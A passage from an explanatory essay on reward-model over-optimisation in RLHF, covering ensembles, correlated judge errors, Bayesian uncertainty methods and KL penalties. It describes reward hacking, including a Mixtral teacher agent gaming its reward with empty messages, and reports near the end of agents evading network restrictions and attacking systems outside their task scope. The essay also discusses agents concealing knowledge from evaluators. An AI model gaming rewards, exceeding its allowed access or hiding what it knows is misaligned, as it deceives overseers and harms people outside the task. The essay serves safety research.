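A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88%. The reward model then scores responses in place of the people. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training changes the language model itself so that it writes higher-scoring responses.

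Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets a very high score, though a person would find it useless. The chance that a batch contains at least one such response is 1% for 10 responses and 63% for 1,000, and a batch of 12,500 almost certainly contains one. Searching a larger batch therefore raises the score but eventually lowers the quality, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. RLHF can over-optimise further because it makes such responses more common.

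*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues for Bengio's Scientist AI, treats this as a reason to use Bayesian methods. A model that keeps only one explanation is sometimes overconfident, and an optimiser will find the "false treasures" that exist only in the model. If several reward models make different errors, comparing the models should expose many of those errors.

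### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this idea with a reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled the training comparisons and later judged the results. The researchers trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, with between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on identical data but with different random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, since human raters often disagree about that much. They combined the five scores in three ways, which an invented example illustrates:

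| Rule | Response A (scores 2, 2, 2, 2, −3) | Response B (0.5 from all five) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lowest score | −3 | 0.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1 | 0.5 |

A has the higher mean score, but B ranks higher under the two cautious rules. If A exploits a flaw that four of the five models share, the fifth model's low score is enough to put A below B under those rules. If all five models gave A a score of 2, A would rank first under every rule.

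With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% with the flipped labels. The cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, but using the ensemble's mean reward did lead to over-optimisation when labels were flipped.

In RLHF, developers usually also penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

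KL(new‖original) = Σ P_new(y) × ln(P_new(y) / P_original(y)),

which is 0 when the two models behave identically and has the nat as its unit. Without this penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. With a penalty weight of 0.01 they did eliminate it, at no notable cost in quality. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably. Ensembles still helped with larger reward models and more data.

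These results are encouraging, but the experiment uses the 7-billion-parameter model as its standard of quality, so any error that model shares with the smaller ones counts as correct.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are limits or approximations of one formula. An imaginary adversary may shift weight towards the reward models with low scores, but it pays a price β for each nat by which it changes the weights. The response's reward r then becomes

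−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β)).

A very large β gives the mean score and a β near 0 gives the lowest score, so varying β moves the formula between a Bayesian average and maximin. With β at 1, response A has a value of −1.42.

The same paper derives a reward from a common formulation that treats reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. The minus signs disappear in this version, and A gets a reward of 1.78, above its mean score of 1. Uncertainty raises a response's reward under this rule, which is the opposite of what developers want when an optimiser can exploit errors. Keeping several hypotheses therefore makes a system cautious only if its decision rule is cautious.

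### Errors that every member shares

Coste's five reward models all started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing summaries that agree with the source. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each task.

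On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest of the three sizes, 3 billion parameters, they agreed with people about Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

The researchers then built ensembles of five and used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above one from the unoptimised language model.

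| What chose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five that differ in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Mean of five that differ in pretraining | 90.0% |

Varying the fine-tuning across ensemble members removed about a seventh of the single model's losses, and varying the pretraining removed about a third. This fits the earlier suspicion that ensembles failed on the WILDS text datasets because their members shared a pretrained network.

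Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors. After RLHF for helpfulness, about 50% of answers came as lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. The ensemble rewarded these changes because all five of its members did.

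People had slightly preferred longer summaries. Every reward model could learn that small preference, and RLHF then pushed summaries far beyond the lengths in the data, where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. As in the earlier shortcut calculation, adding models to the ensemble helps little when nearly all of them learn the same rule.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion than Coste's group, perhaps partly because of the choice of judge. They found more over-optimisation when they replaced the larger reward model as judge with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the preference data. A judge trained on the same comparisons apparently fails to detect some of the same flaws.

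Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this limit into a formula. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 1.98. No number of judges would be worth more than two.

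They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all the judges give a response 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and every judge overrated it by 3. Developers need an outside measure of quality, such as a program that checks the answer. If that measure is noisy, developers can't distinguish its noise from an error that all the judges share, but they can correct for this with two outside measures whose errors are independent.

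### Uncertainty in the last layer

One alternative to an ensemble is a single reward model with a Bayesian last layer. The pretrained network describes each response as a list of numbers z, and the score is a weighted sum of these numbers with uncertain weights. The standard deviation of the score is

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z),

where H combines the prior with the differences between the responses in each training pair. Suppose the prior contributes 1 to H for each feature. If no pair of responses differed in some feature, the uncertainty about its weight stays at 1. If 99 pairs differed by one unit in that feature alone, it falls to 1/√100 = 0.1. Such a model can be unsure about a response with an unusual feature, provided the pretrained network represents that feature. It would give little warning about length, because the training pairs differ in length all the time.

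*RewardUQ* (2026) compares this method with several types of ensemble, using pretrained networks of up to 32 billion parameters. The score rewards confident correct predictions about human preferences and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small output networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice and size of the pretrained network mattered more than the method. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which method would best prevent over-optimisation.

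A single model is also preferable because it needs less compute than an ensemble. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes the compute that ensembles need as prohibitive for large language models during reinforcement learning, and proposes a single reward model that predicts both a score and a range for that score.

### Bayesian fine-tuning

Nobody can represent a good posterior over all the weights of a large language model, so researchers treat only a small set of added weights as uncertain. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune, leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin dimension is 8, W₀ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536. Ordinary fine-tuning finds one setting of A and B, whereas Bayesian fine-tuning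 estimates a distribution over settings, draws perhaps ten of them and averages their predictions. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) shrinks the uncertain part further, so that it needs only about 1,000 extra parameters.

Bayesian fine-tuning treats everything the network learned in pretraining as certain, so the sampled models have the same limitation as reward models that differ only in fine-tuning. Poor results from Bayesian fine-tuning would not refute Bengio's plan, because the plan relies on a network that generates hypotheses rather than one with uncertain weights.

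Bayesian fine-tuning usually aims to correct overconfidence. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark by Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on maths questions with diagrams hardly changed a model's accuracy (50.2% before and 51.3% after) but made it much more confident in its wrong answers. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the right answer fell from about 17% to below 1%.

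Temperature scaling is a far simpler correction, in which developers divide all of a model's raw scores by one number, T, which they choose using held-out data. If one of two answers scores 2 points higher, the model gives it a probability of 88%, and setting T to 2 reduces this to 73%. Scaling never changes the ranking of the answers. In the benchmark's results on familiar questions, temperature scaling was often competitive with recent Bayesian methods.

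They argue that the standard tests leave little room for Bayesian methods to help. On one set of science questions, for example, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Differences between the methods also shrank as training data grew.

Unfamiliar questions are a better test, because temperature scaling applies the same correction to every question, while sampled models can disagree more when a question is unlike the training data. One benchmark task is to give the output of a logic circuit. Developers can train a model on circuits drawn as diagrams and test it on the same kind of circuit written as formulas, to check whether uncertainty rises when only the presentation changes. The researchers found clearer differences between the methods when they used a wider range of shifts than earlier work had.

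*Bayesian-LoRA* reports reductions in calibration error of up to 84%, using about 1.2 times the training resources of ordinary LoRA. The 84% figure is the developers' own best result, and they describe the method's accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data only as competitive. As with image networks, the evidence for better calibration is stronger than for more correct answers. I would want an independent comparison on unfamiliar questions, including an ensemble of separately pretrained models, before choosing the Bayesian version.

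Some researchers have also applied Bayesian fine-tuning to reward models. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used the resulting uncertainty estimates to reduce over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling.

### Staying close to an imitator

The KL penalty in RLHF keeps a language model close to a base model that has learned to predict human text. The reasoning is that people rarely do terrible things, so a model that stays close to a human imitator rarely will either. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this reasoning can fail when the imitator is Bayesian.

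Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. An agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the person. Training brings the imitator close to the person in only one direction of the KL divergence, so an agent close to the imitator may still be far from the person.

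Their main theorem is about a Bayesian whose prior, like Bengio's, favours short programs. For any program that predicts the person's behaviour, there is a longer program that makes the same predictions until a certain event happens, and from then on predicts whatever behaviour earns the most reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the longer program has about a millionth of the original's weight. Until the event happens, both programs fit the data equally well, so more data doesn't change this ratio.

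When the event happens, the imitator assigns reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million. An agent can then switch to this behaviour for a one-time penalty of at most about ln(2^20) ≈ 14 nats, however long the behaviour continues. The constraint is weakest after simple events that have never happened before, and the theory predicts that such events will keep occurring even after extensive training.

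To look for this effect in practice, the researchers trained an agent based on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. The reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agents, acting as teachers, learned to send empty messages, because the student then tended to send empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that share of real teachers would repeatedly ignore a student this way. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts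 and preferred the original model's teaching to that of agents with a 20-nat budget 89% of the time.

The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that an optimiser can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, and that a limit on the average divergence per word would allow this in a long conversation. But Mixtral isn't an exact Bayesian, and the result was bad teaching, not a catastrophe. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that reward-seeking policies are simple in general, because silence is simple whatever the reward.

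The proposed remedy is Cohen's earlier imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns it and asks for help when the hypotheses disagree. If the true hypothesis is among them, an agent is at least as far from this imitator as from the person being imitated, so limiting its distance from the imitator also limits its distance from the person. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for a language model. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble might be a step towards one, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. The errors that Eisenstein found shared across ensemble members are a good reason for that hesitation.

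*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on fixed data, which keeps the model closer to the original, can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from new responses.

### Misunderstanding or disregard

Greenblatt expected errors from spurious correlations to fade as models improve. He worried more about models that know what is going on but don't report it, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

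Results from reward models give his first claim limited support. In Eisenstein's experiments, accuracy on Reddit summaries rose from 65.8% for the smallest models to 71.4% for models about 14 times larger. But larger reward models still overrated the summaries they had chosen, relative to models with different pretraining. *RewardUQ* also found that its combined score improved less and less with size, and attributes this to overconfidence in larger models. All these models are small by 2026 standards, so the trend may not hold for the best current ones.

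Reports on recent agents are more relevant. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside evaluators described agents that got around network restrictions or attacked computer systems outside the scope of their tasks, both in simulations and in the real world. Some of these attacks took many technical steps, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain them.

It is harder to tell whether the agents misunderstood what people wanted, and the answer may differ between cases. If a faulty test setup connects an agent to the real internet, the agent may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. But an agent that works around a block has probably noticed it. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated one break-in and judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. That looks more like disregard for the task's limits than failure to understand the task.

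But an agent can register a block without recognising that developers want it to respect the block. Suppose an agent could never cross the limits of its environment during training. "Complete the task" and "complete the task within the limits" would then earn the same reward every time, just as "go right" and "reach the coin" did. The agent might learn to describe the limits correctly when asked, yet act on the goal that ignores them. Greenblatt contrasts confused models with models that withhold what they know, which leaves out models that have the relevant facts but have learned the wrong goal. An ensemble might detect this problem by comparing its members' hypotheses about the goal, if some had learned to respect the limits, but their predictions about the facts would all agree.

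Evaluators could separate these explanations better with experiments than with incident reports. They could describe the situation to a fresh copy of the agent and ask whether the action is allowed. If the copy reliably answers no, the agent probably knew the rule. They could also state the limit more clearly and see whether violations stop, though clearer wording might make the rule more prominent to an agent that already understood it. Incident reports rarely allow such comparisons, and they cover only violations that someone noticed and chose to publish. An agent's written reasoning may also not reflect what determined its actions.

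Greenblatt's worry about knowledge that a model doesn't report needs a different kind of evidence. An agent that breaks a rule and leaves a full record in the logs has not hidden the violation. To find hidden knowledge, evaluators would have to know the truth, establish that the model represents it, and observe the model reporting something else. Investigations that begin with a visible violation will usually miss successful concealment, so its absence from incident reports is weak evidence that it is rare.
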